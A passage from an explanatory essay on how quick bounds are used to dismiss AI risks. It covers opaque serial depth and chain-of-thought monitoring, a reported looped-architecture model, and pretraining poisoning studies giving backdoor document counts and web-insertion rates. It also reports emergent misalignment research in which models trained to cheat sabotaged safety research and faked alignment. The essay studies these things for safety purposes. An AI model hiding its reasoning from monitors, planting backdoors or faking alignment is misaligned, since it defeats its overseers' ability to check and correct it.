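The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Making a network wider adds a lot of computation but very little depth. If the hidden layers had 1,024 neurons instead of four, each of the two sums would take 10 rounds instead of two, and the depth would rise to 25, while the number of weights would grow from 24 to more than a million.

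Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read. In an ordinary language model the tokens are readable, so the opaque serial depth is the depth of a single forward pass, however long the answer is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on this depth by hand for Gemma 3, a family of models whose weights Google has published. In these bounds, T is the number of tokens in the text.

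| Model | Depth | Depth at the longest text allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times the parameters of the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps (less than 0.2%) to the largest model's depth.

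Other designs scale differently. A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so the chain can get longer with every token. Some experimental models skip the tokens and feed their final internal state, a long list of numbers, back into the first layer. The table below gives the growth rates, where L is the number of layers and D is the width, the number of values that represent each token. The last column illustrates these rates with L = 60, D = 4,096 and T = 131,072. It sets every unknown constant to one, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

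| Design | Opaque serial depth grows with | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | L (log T + log D) | 1,740 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 1.6 million |
| Transformer that reasons in unreadable states for N steps | N L (log T + log D) | 17 million if N = 10,000 |
| Model with unreadable memory that persists between queries | No limit from L, T or D | None |

The recurrent network is about 900 times deeper than the ordinary Transformer. The bound on unwritten reasoning therefore depends on the architecture, which developers can change.

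### Redwood Research's stricter definition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let users decide what counts as readable, and acknowledged that this choice greatly affects the result. Later in 2026, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposed a fixed rule in *an operationalization of opaque serial depth*. Text counts as readable if the model learned to produce it by imitating human material in pretraining and developers have added no new symbols whose meaning only the model has learned. Blends of several tokens don't count, nor does text that developers have trained the model to use as a code for its internal states.

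Redwood also changed the circuit. A gate may compute any function that turns two 32-bit numbers into one, and the whole circuit may have at most 10^26 gates. Under these rules the depth of Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954:

22 layers × 73 + 4 layers × 79 + 32 for choosing the token = 1,954

Much of the saving comes from fitting two 16-bit numbers into one 32-bit number, and from letting one gate do both a multiplication and an addition. Nothing about the model changed, so a depth figure means little unless the counting rule comes with it. For a standard Transformer, Redwood gives a rule of thumb:

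Depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17), with each logarithm rounded up

For Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, a width of 1,152 and a maximum of 32,768 tokens, this comes to 26 × 76 = 1,976, close to the full calculation.

By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and its researchers would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. They find that depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth should rise by about 22% a year and double in three to four years, but 1,000 steps of reasoning in unreadable states would multiply it by 1,000 at once. So the measure separates current models from the designs that worry Redwood most, even if each figure is off by a factor of two or three.

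Depth is only a proxy for hidden reasoning and can overstate or understate it. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large Chinese model, 12,200 steps of depth come from a procedure that repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers. The procedure has no learned weights and could not contain a plan, so Redwood regards the high figure as a flaw in the definition of depth. Mamba, a recurrent design, is only moderately deeper than a comparable Transformer, because a parallel calculation can produce the same results. It looks deeper because developers usually run it one token at a time.

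The measure can also make a model look more transparent than it is. Text that became garbled during training still counts as readable, because Redwood wanted something developers could calculate before they trained the model. Text diffusion models, which draft many tokens at once and revise the whole draft several times, can also have a low depth if they pass only tokens between drafts. Redwood suspects those drafts would be harder for people to follow than an ordinary chain of thought.

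### How many steps does a plan need?

These calculations give an upper bound on how many serial steps a model can take without writing anything down. Ruling out a threat model also requires a lower bound on how many steps the threat would require, and there is much less evidence for that number. Without it, nobody can calculate the margin between the two.

Complexity theory offers some support for such bounds. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve certain problems that an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in Markov decision processes, which model choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. A network of limited depth should therefore struggle to do much planning in one forward pass.

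But "shallow" here describes how depth grows as the problem gets larger. The result doesn't give a minimum depth for a plan of a particular size, and a dangerous plan might involve only a few dozen decisions. We also can't safely use the number of steps a person would write down as the minimum, because a calculation that people do as a long series of steps may have a short parallel version, as addition does.

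Some theorems do specify a size, but it can be absurdly large. One theorem about the limits of Transformers applies only when the input is about 10^(10^34) tokens long, while the inputs in tests of models run to hundreds or thousands of tokens. Such figures can arise when a threshold contains an exponent that is multiplied by a constant with each added layer. For example, if the threshold were the model's width raised to the power 16^L, where L is the number of layers, then a model with 28 layers and a width of 10,000 would have a threshold of about 10^(2×10^34) tokens. Like many bounds in learning theory, the theorem is true but vacuous for any model that people will build.

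Other researchers have tested how many steps models can manage. The easiest test is a two-hop question, where the model has to recall one fact and use it to find another. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of American states, a model has to recall that there are 50 states and that element 50 is tin. It must answer immediately, without writing "50" first.

In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts, so that the models could not have memorised the combined answer, and taught the two facts in each pair in separate documents. The models could combine the facts when they wrote out the middle step, but did no better than chance without a chain of thought. If that had been a general limit, the case for relying on written reasoning would have been very strong, because almost every plan takes more than two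 lookups.

The limit turned out to be narrower, and the researchers revised the paper. Models could do two-hop reasoning when they had to combine an invented fact with one they already knew from pretraining. The failure with two invented facts was probably related to how the models had learned them. Fine-tuning on a small set of made-up statements is a poor imitation of pretraining, where a fact appears many times in different contexts.

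In January 2026, Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt published *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning on natural facts*. Without writing out its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions about real facts. Anyone who had used the 2024 result to rule out unwritten reasoning would have been wrong.

These scores are still far below what the circuit bound allows. The open models have depths in the thousands, yet a frontier model missed most questions that needed three lookups. Each lookup takes many gates, and a network has to learn to arrange its lookups in the right order across its layers. The bound is therefore safe as an upper limit, but models could improve a lot without exceeding it.

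### The Astra case

*OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (The Information, 1 September 2026) reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Models with recurrent depth, also known as looped Transformers, run the same block of layers several times before producing a token, so 30 layers run four times have the depth of 120 layers but the weights of only 30. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that looped models in some studies matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power.

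For people who relied on the depth bound, this was alarming news. Greenblatt said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* ("Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal states that people can't read.)

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the next day, described this as reassuring. The bound depends on total depth, and a model with 32 layers run twice is no deeper than one with 64 layers run once. The post's guess, based on Pachocki's statement, was that Astra used three or four loops.

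The statement gives only a ratio to GPT-4, though, and OpenAI has kept that model's design secret since releasing it in 2023. Redwood thinks the company's later models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. At the usual growth rate of 22% a year, depth would take more than five years to triple.

Greenblatt also asked whether OpenAI could increase the number of loops later. A developer can't easily add layers to a finished model, but may be able to run a looped one for longer. An experimental model called Huginn was trained with up to 32 loops and could use 64 afterwards. It's unclear whether this works at the scale of a frontier model, and the largest looped model in the post's survey used only two loops. Until this is known, a model's low depth today is weak evidence about its depth next year.

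Geoffrey Irving, who had been asking circuit complexity specialists about such arguments, had a more basic objection. Their shared view was that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low. Irving wrote that if the depth between tokens is in the hundreds, "this is a fake bound". The forum post interprets this as hundreds of layers, because existing models already perform more than 100 serial operations per token.

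Sorting shows how much a fairly shallow circuit can do. A bitonic network, a standard sorting circuit, compares many pairs of numbers at a time and can sort 2^20 numbers, about a million, in 20 × 21 ÷ 2 = 210 rounds. A depth limit in the thousands can't rule out this circuit, though nobody would expect a language model to learn it and fit it into one forward pass.

There is also no agreed threshold for how much serial depth is too much. The alignment researcher Fabien Roger had earlier suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if no more than 100,000 serial operations pass between readable steps. Roger counted about 400 for a forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which would allow 250 loops. Under Redwood's rule of thumb, GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, has a depth of about 8,000, so the same threshold would allow only 12 loops. Both ways of counting are reasonable,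 but they differ twentyfold, so a threshold set using one can't be applied to figures from the other.

Even a twofold increase could matter. The forum post cites research on how long a task, measured by the time a person would need, models can complete without a chain of thought. In that research the length doubled for every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. If the relationship held for looped models, doubling the depth would allow tasks about six times as long:

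2^(log 2 ÷ log 1.3) ≈ 6.2

According to the post, the experiments behind the 1.3 had several confounding factors, and loops probably help less than separate layers do. The sixfold figure is therefore closer to a pessimistic guess than a forecast. It still shows why a difference of at most a factor of two in depth could mean a larger difference in ability.

### Depth per token and depth per answer

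Another forum writer questioned whether a limit on loops per token bounds the depth of a whole answer. A model stores intermediate results for each token so that later tokens can use them. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer can only use results from lower layers, so information can't return to the bottom. Some looped models save memory by sharing storage between loops, which can let layers use results from higher up.

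Suppose a model runs 10 loops per token but can store the results of only five. The result of the sixth loop overwrites that of the first. When the model processes the next token, its first loop reads the result of the previous token's sixth loop, and the calculation can continue for another six loops. Over 1,000 tokens, the longest chain would be about 6,000 loops long, although no token received more than 10. The longest chain would therefore grow with the length of the answer, as it does in a recurrent network.

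Huginn's developers describe this design and point out that it makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. There is no public evidence that Astra uses it. Pachocki didn't specify whether "depth" referred to one token or a whole answer. A commenter on the post thought that OpenAI's statements would be close to lying if the model shared storage in this way. The objection is still worth raising about any looped model, because a correct bound on the wrong unit can fail to rule out the threat.

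The same writer then built a test called LatentMathBench. Each problem gives starting values for a few variables, followed by a list of random instructions such as "b = b - d". The model has to state the final value of one variable without writing out any reasoning, and the writer confirmed that the models used no reasoning tokens. A model's score is the number of instructions at which it still gets half the problems right.

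Astra's score was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times that of GPT-4. The writer said this proved nothing by itself, but found it surprising for a model with at most twice GPT-4's depth. Astra could also guess some answers to long, simple problems from statistical patterns, without working through every step, because multiplication and division produce some results much more often than others. So the writer made two harder variants, one that only swaps values and one that uses addition, subtraction and a bit-by-bit operation called exclusive or. Every model did worse on these, and Astra's lead fell to about three times.

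Even the swaps are an imperfect measure of serial depth. Two successive swaps amount to one rearrangement, and any two rearrangements combine into another, so a circuit could combine 1,000 swaps in 10 rounds. A high score might mean that Astra has more depth or that it has learned a better parallel method. The writer considers a single-variable version of the arithmetic variant the best test of step-by-step calculation.

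None of the scores contradict Pachocki. GPT-4 may have used only a small part of its depth, in which case a better-trained model could go much further with the same number of layers. The writer concluded that depth, however OpenAI defines it, is a poor proxy for how well a model reasons without writing. Redwood notes that OpenAI itself found Astra's chain of thought substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. Redwood thinks greater depth plausibly contributed but says the cause is unclear.

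Pachocki had said in September that monitoring would get harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. In November 2026 he and OpenAI colleagues published evidence for this in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* Among other things, they measured how well models perform with no chain of thought. Some architectural changes improved this performance, but so did lower perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of eight, for example, is like choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers lower perplexity in the ordinary course of making better models, with more data, more parameters or better training methods. The group called its measures imperfect, but expects chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models get more intelligent.

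draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered further evidence that the two go together and asked every frontier company to publish the relationship for its own models. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar trend from its tests of unreleased models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes several of the properties that make systems monitorable as weakening. A company could therefore keep depth exactly where it is and still see its models do more without writing anything down. The depth bound would remain true throughout, and it would say less and less about which plans a model had to put into words.

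## Bounds from storage capacity and from shares of training data

Other quick bounds apply to what training can put into a model. Most divide something by the size of the training data. For example, an attacker might control only a millionth of the text, or a model might have two bytes of storage for each image in its training set. Such averages are usually correct, but a threat model may require only a few items that are far from the average, and the average doesn't show how many of those there are.

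### Poisoned training data

Developers collect most of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In a poisoning attack, someone plants documents there, hoping they will enter the training data and change how a model behaves. The aim is usually a backdoor, which changes the model's behaviour only when its input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they seldom reveal the backdoor.

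Researchers used to measure these attacks as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1% of the data. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. The simplest attack, a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, persisted through that training even when the attacker controlled only 0.001% of the data.

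If an attacker needs to plant a fixed percentage of the training text, they have to plant more documents as models grow, because larger models train on more text. This bound would be reassuring, since the number of documents becomes absurd for the largest models. But Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so a given percentage always meant the same number of tokens, and their experiments could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered.

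Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated them. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set also contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the gibberish backdoor. The team also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

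At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. With 250, adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable as gibberish. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. An attacker who believed in the 0.1% figure would have planted far too many:

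0.1% of 260 billion tokens = 260 million tokens

260 million ÷ 1,680 ≈ 155,000 documents

155,000 ÷ 250 ≈ 620 times too many

| Training text | Documents needed at 0.1% | Multiple of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | 7,100 | 29 |
| 40 billion tokens (2 billion parameters) | 24,000 | 95 |
| 140 billion tokens (7 billion parameters) | 83,000 | 330 |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | 155,000 | 620 |
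| 170 trillion tokens (a frontier model of 2026) | 100 million | 400,000 |

The last row uses the amount of text implied by Nesov's estimate for a frontier model, and nobody has published a poisoning experiment of that size. If the pattern holds that far, the old bound was most misleading for the largest models, where it looked safest. The mistake was in the requirement, and the earlier work contained hints of it, since 0.001% of 100 billion tokens is only about 600 documents of this length.

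Clean text probably dilutes the poison so little because hardly any of it contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution. They found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. It also held in fine-tuning, where increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

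The study tested simple backdoors in models that are small by current standards. When the team continued to train the German-switching models on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, and the team did not test whether its backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model leak data.

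In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried something harder, a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set, then trained the models as agents on clean data. Larger models were more vulnerable. With the more effective of two types of trigger, a model with 4 billion parameters issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, compared with 52% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 0.6 billion.

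With the less effective trigger, one 4-billion-parameter model responded to 20% of prompts at the 0.1% poisoning rate. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the share fell to 1.4%. Those 2,500 documents were ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, though they were shorter and contained only slightly more text in total. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that some kinds of backdoor would need more than 250 documents.

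An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. About 72% of comments survived when software extracted the text from a page, and 5.5% of the extracted pages then passed the filters that developers use to remove low-quality text:

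0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible with automated posting. So the attack takes much more effort than "250 documents" suggests, but not enough to dismiss it. Anthropic argues that attackers' main difficulty was always getting any page into the training data, since someone who could guarantee one page could make it longer.

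The same method did rule out advertisements as a route for the attack. Web crawlers save the text of a page without the main content of its ads, so practically nothing an attacker put in an ad would reach the model. This conclusion holds however few documents the attack requires.

The corrupted share of the training data is still the right measure for some kinds of damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much corrupted training text worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text, and found that the increase in perplexity followed a power law in the corrupted share. A few hundred bad documents among billions will therefore hardly affect a model's general quality, and developers who check only that will probably miss a backdoor.

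A smaller share of poisoned data can even be more dangerous than a larger one. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model told to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, in reply to requests that did not mention Michael. After training on the mixture, the copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

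The poisoned share had fallen from 100% to under 5%. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists provided a contrast. The name and the task always appeared together in the poisoned lists, so either could have explained the German. The clean lists had the same task without the name, which left the name as the only explanation. Developers could therefore test a suspicious batch of data on its own, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor when they add it to the rest of their training data.

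### What a model can memorise

People have used a similar average to argue that models cannot store their training data. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that the image generator Stable Diffusion is a four-gigabyte file based on more than five billion images, which leaves less than one byte per image. Lower counts of the training set raise the average to two bytes (for two billion images) or 25 bytes (for 160 million). Even a compressed picture takes perhaps 50,000 bytes, so the model clearly can't contain copies of all its training images. Some commentators went further and thought it unlikely to contain much beyond general patterns.

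In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nasr, Hayes and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, generated 500 pictures from each, and searched the resulting 175 million pictures for groups of near-identical images. They found 109 near-copies of training images, including photographs of recognisable people. Most of the originals appeared at least 100 times in the training data. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery* (2023) also found cases of Stable Diffusion copying its training data.

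These copies fit within the storage limit. At 50,000 bytes each, 109 images take up 5.5 megabytes, or about 0.14% of the file. The whole file could hold at most 80,000 images of that size, or 0.004% of the two billion in the training set, so Stable Diffusion can reproduce only a tiny fraction of them. But a single copied photograph may be enough to breach someone's privacy or lead to a lawsuit.

Duplicates are the main reason why the average, which assumes that each image gets an equal share of the file, is misleading. Training reduces the total error over everything the model sees, so if a picture appears 1,000 times, storing it once reduces the error on all 1,000 appearances. A copy of 50,000 bytes then takes up only 50 bytes per appearance. Duplicates are also common. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023) cites an estimate that almost a third of the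 two billion images are near-duplicates of others.

But a model can also memorise an image that appears only once in its training set. Nasr and colleagues tried to extract the 500 most unusual images in the training set of Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and recovered three that had no duplicates. The same method recovered none of the 10,000 most unusual images from Stable Diffusion, which has 890 million parameters. They attribute the difference to Imagen's greater capacity and its longer training on a smaller dataset. Because they mostly searched for duplicated images, their results are a poor guide to how often models memorise unique ones.

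Morris and colleagues (2025) measured the storage capacity of language models in *How much do language models memorize?* by training them on random strings. Such strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with 70 billion parameters can hold about 250 billion bits, or 31 gigabytes. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on about 15 trillion tokens, so the model can store only about a sixtieth of a bit per training token.

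By that average, the model could not remember a single sentence. Yet a novel of 130,000 tokens needs only a tiny part of the total. Even without compression, a token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits:

130,000 × 17 ≈ 2.2 million bits

250 billion ÷ 2.2 million ≈ 110,000

So the novel would use about one part in 110,000 of the model's capacity. A popular novel may appear on the web many times, in full or in quoted excerpts.

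*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 models had memorised about ten times as much of some books as the researchers had estimated in the worst case. This finding prompted them to try reconstructing a whole book, which they would not previously have believed possible. They succeeded by giving a model a single passage of the original text and having it continue from its own output.

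A later study, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), tested four commercial models on 14 books. The output often followed the original almost word for word for at least part of the first chapter and then diverged. The researchers describe their results as a loose lower bound, since a model may have memorised text that their method failed to extract. A failed extraction is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a book. The storage limit doesn't help much to rule out memorisation either, because it would allow a large model to contain tens of thousands of novels.

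These dismissals went wrong by treating the average storage per item as the maximum for any one item, not because of the total capacity.

### Bits from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training procedure makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Developers use this method heavily to improve models' reasoning and ability to act as agents. A common safety worry is that a model might pick up new aims during this training, such as getting a high score by any means. The bound against this worry starts from the fact that a reward contains little information.

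An attempt at a task is called an episode. If the reward is simply pass or fail, the information in it depends on the probability p of passing:

Information per episode = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits

A pass/fail result gives at most one bit of information, when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10% it gives 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue that k attempts at a problem give no more than k bits of useful information. The attempts may contain many thousands of tokens, but the model wrote those, and most of the information in them is noise.

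If every reward is pass or fail, a million episodes can provide at most a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. Graded scores and written feedback can carry more. The 125-kilobyte limit doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't instil new aims, even if a full description of an agent's aims would be much longer, because training doesn't have to build those aims from nothing.

A model that has read much of the internet already contains detailed representations of many kinds of character, including honest assistants, flatterers and cheats. Training may only have to select one:

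Bits needed to select one of N equally likely dispositions = log₂ N

Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 dispositions, and 20 bits are enough to pick one of about a million. In principle, ten well-chosen episodes could supply ten bits. Real training is much less efficient, but even if it wasted 99.9% of the information, 10,000 episodes would be enough. Developers use far more episodes than that, so this bound can't justify dismissing the threat model.

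Studies of small updates support the idea that reinforcement learning mostly draws on abilities a model already has. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* found that a model's reasoning could improve when training adjusted as few as 13 numbers, which contain 208 bits at 16 bits each. That is too few to describe how to do mathematics, so most of the skill must have come from pretraining. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) tested larger updates on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model scored 79.3% on a set of hard mathematics problems with the smallest update, which had 2.7 million adjustable numbers, and no larger update did better.

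The bits argument does rule out other things. Suppose a developer worries that a model has learned the answers to its training problems by heart. An update of b bits can produce at most 2^b different models, and a standard result in statistics then limits how much better the model can do on n training problems than on new ones of the same kind:

Gap in accuracy ≤ √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2n)

Here δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 208 bits, 10,000 problems and a 5% chance of failure, the gap is at most 9 percentage points. With 2.7 million numbers of 16 bits each, the formula gives about 3,900 percentage points, which is vacuous. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) refines this argument and compresses the update to as little as one number to make the bound tight enough to be useful.

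The same reasoning shows that 1,000 pass-or-fail episodes can't teach a model a random 10,000-bit password. The password has no simpler description and the model has never seen it, so the episodes would have to supply every bit. They wouldn't have to supply every bit of an aim, because people have written about nearly all aims.

Experiments on emergent misalignment show that narrow training can bring out a much broader character. In the best-known one, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. When they then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code, it sometimes recommended harmful actions or said that AI should enslave humanity. The fine-tuning data did not contain those opinions, so the model must have drawn on its pretraining.

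Clarke and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that showed a harmless version of the effect. GPT-4.1 learned to answer questions about birds using 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. It then wrote about unrelated subjects in the manner of a 19th-century person. The names only indicated a period. They contained no information about Victorian politics or technology, which the model had already learned about elsewhere.

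Clarke and colleagues also tested misalignment directly, with 970 training examples. In a fifth of them, an assistant cheated on a low-stakes task after an instruction that only the score mattered. The rest were ordinary answers under an ordinary instruction. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 15.7% of the time when given the score instruction, compared with 6.7% after training only on the cheating examples. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed close to what it was before training. About 200 examples of low-stakes cheating were therefore enough to affect the model's answers to unrelated questions, but the effect was modest and depended on the instruction.

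All three experiments used fine-tuning on written examples, which carry far more than one bit each, so they don't show how many episodes of reinforcement learning would be needed. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), gives more direct evidence. The model was first trained on documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, and then learned to use them through reinforcement learning. As it did, it also became more likely to sabotage safety research and to pretend to be aligned, although the reward never depended on either.

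Anyone still using the bits argument would have to show that a particular aim was absent from the model before training, or so unlikely that selecting it would take more bits than the rewards could provide. Nobody knows how to do that for a frontier model. It is also unclear whether a model's dispositions are separate items that training chooses between, so the figure of 1,024 is only an illustration. But the objection holds if even a few dangerous dispositions are easy to reach, and the experiments suggest that some are.

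### Evolution's information bottleneck

Another argument about bits concerns how suddenly AI might improve. Some alignment researchers expect a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities leap ahead and the methods that had kept it safe stop working. They often point to human evolution. Natural selection improved animals slowly for hundreds of millions of years, and then humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in almost no time by evolutionary standards. By analogy, training might produce a learner inside the AI that improves much faster than training could improve it.

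Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, rejects the analogy. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human leap to an information bottleneck that AI training doesn't have:

1. Animals learn throughout their lives, and a generation takes many billions of learning steps between them.
2. When the generation dies, everything it learned is lost.
3. Some animals leave more offspring than others, which slightly changes the species' genes. On this account, only that change reaches the next generation.

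A person who took one learning step per second would take about 800 million in a 25-year generation, during which natural selection acts once. Culture let humans keep some of the learning that would otherwise be lost, because parents could teach their children and later write things down. Pope thinks the leap came mainly from this change rather than from a sudden improvement in how human brains learn. In AI training, each step adjusts the weights directly and the next step starts from the result. AI training has no comparable wasted learning to recover, so AI shouldn't be able to make the same leap.

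The main dispute is over this account of evolution, which *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to Pope, calls misleading. Other animals also pass on what they learn. Young songbirds copy the songs of adults, and young chimpanzees learn to use tools by watching their elders. If getting some learning past the bottleneck were enough, other species might have made rapid progress too. Something else about humans must have mattered, perhaps how much they could pass on or how accurately. Without knowing what it was, it is hard to be sure that AI has no equivalent.

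Another critic objected to the word "no" in Pope's title, arguing that even if culture fully explains the human leap, the leap is still an example of abilities growing much faster than the process that produced them. Historical comparisons are never exact, and discarding every case with a known explanation would leave few to learn from. On this view, Pope has weakened the evidence from evolution, perhaps greatly, but has not eliminated it.

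Language models also have a bottleneck outside training. Whatever a model works out during a task is normally lost when the task ends, and the next task starts from the same weights. Millions of copies can work at once, so the total loss is large. Developers can recover some of it by letting agents keep notes or by training new models on records of past work. How much AI would gain from this is an open question that Pope's comparison with training does not resolve. Pope also left open other ways AI could improve quickly, including AI systems that do AI research.

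## Research directions dismissed by extrapolation or by theory

People sometimes dismiss a research direction by extending a trend until it reaches an absurd number, or by relying on a theorem about what a type of system cannot do, rather than by counting a resource such as chips or bits. Machine learning has well-known cases of both that are old enough to compare with what happened.

### The MATH benchmark and 10^35 parameters

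In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced a dataset of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model they tested, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, solved 6.9%. On a sample of 20 problems, a university student who disliked mathematics solved 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 90%. They calculated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, which they called "impractical".

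The calculation assumes a log-linear trend, in which every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of percentage points. The scores for four sizes of GPT-2 were 5.4% (0.1 billion parameters), 6.2% (0.3 billion), 6.4% (0.7 billion) and 6.9% (1.5 billion). A line through the smallest and largest reproduces the published figure:

1. Going from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters is a factor of 15, or 1.18 powers of ten. Accuracy rose by 1.5 points, which is 1.28 points per power of ten.
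2. A score of 40% is 33.1 points above 6.9%.
3. At 1.28 points each, 33.1 points take about 26 powers of ten.
4. 1.5×10^9 × 10^26 ≈ 10^35 parameters.

The slope is so shallow that a small change in it greatly changes the answer. In the table, the larger model's score stays at 6.9% while its gain over the smaller model varies.

| Gain from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Points per tenfold increase | Parameters needed for 40% |
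|---|---|---|
| 1.0 point | 0.85 | 10^48 |
| 1.5 points (measured) | 1.28 | 10^35 |
| 2.0 points | 1.70 | 10^29 |
| 5.0 points | 4.25 | 10^17 |

The difference between two such scores on the 5,000 test problems has an expected random error of about half a point. So even if the trend was real, the exponent could easily have been off by ten.

The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. A straight line eventually passes 100%, so it can't be right indefinitely. An S-shaped curve through the same two scores, with the logarithm of the odds rising steadily, reaches 40% at about 10^19 parameters. That is still almost 20 million times the size of the largest model discussed below, so a better curve would have led to the same dismissal.

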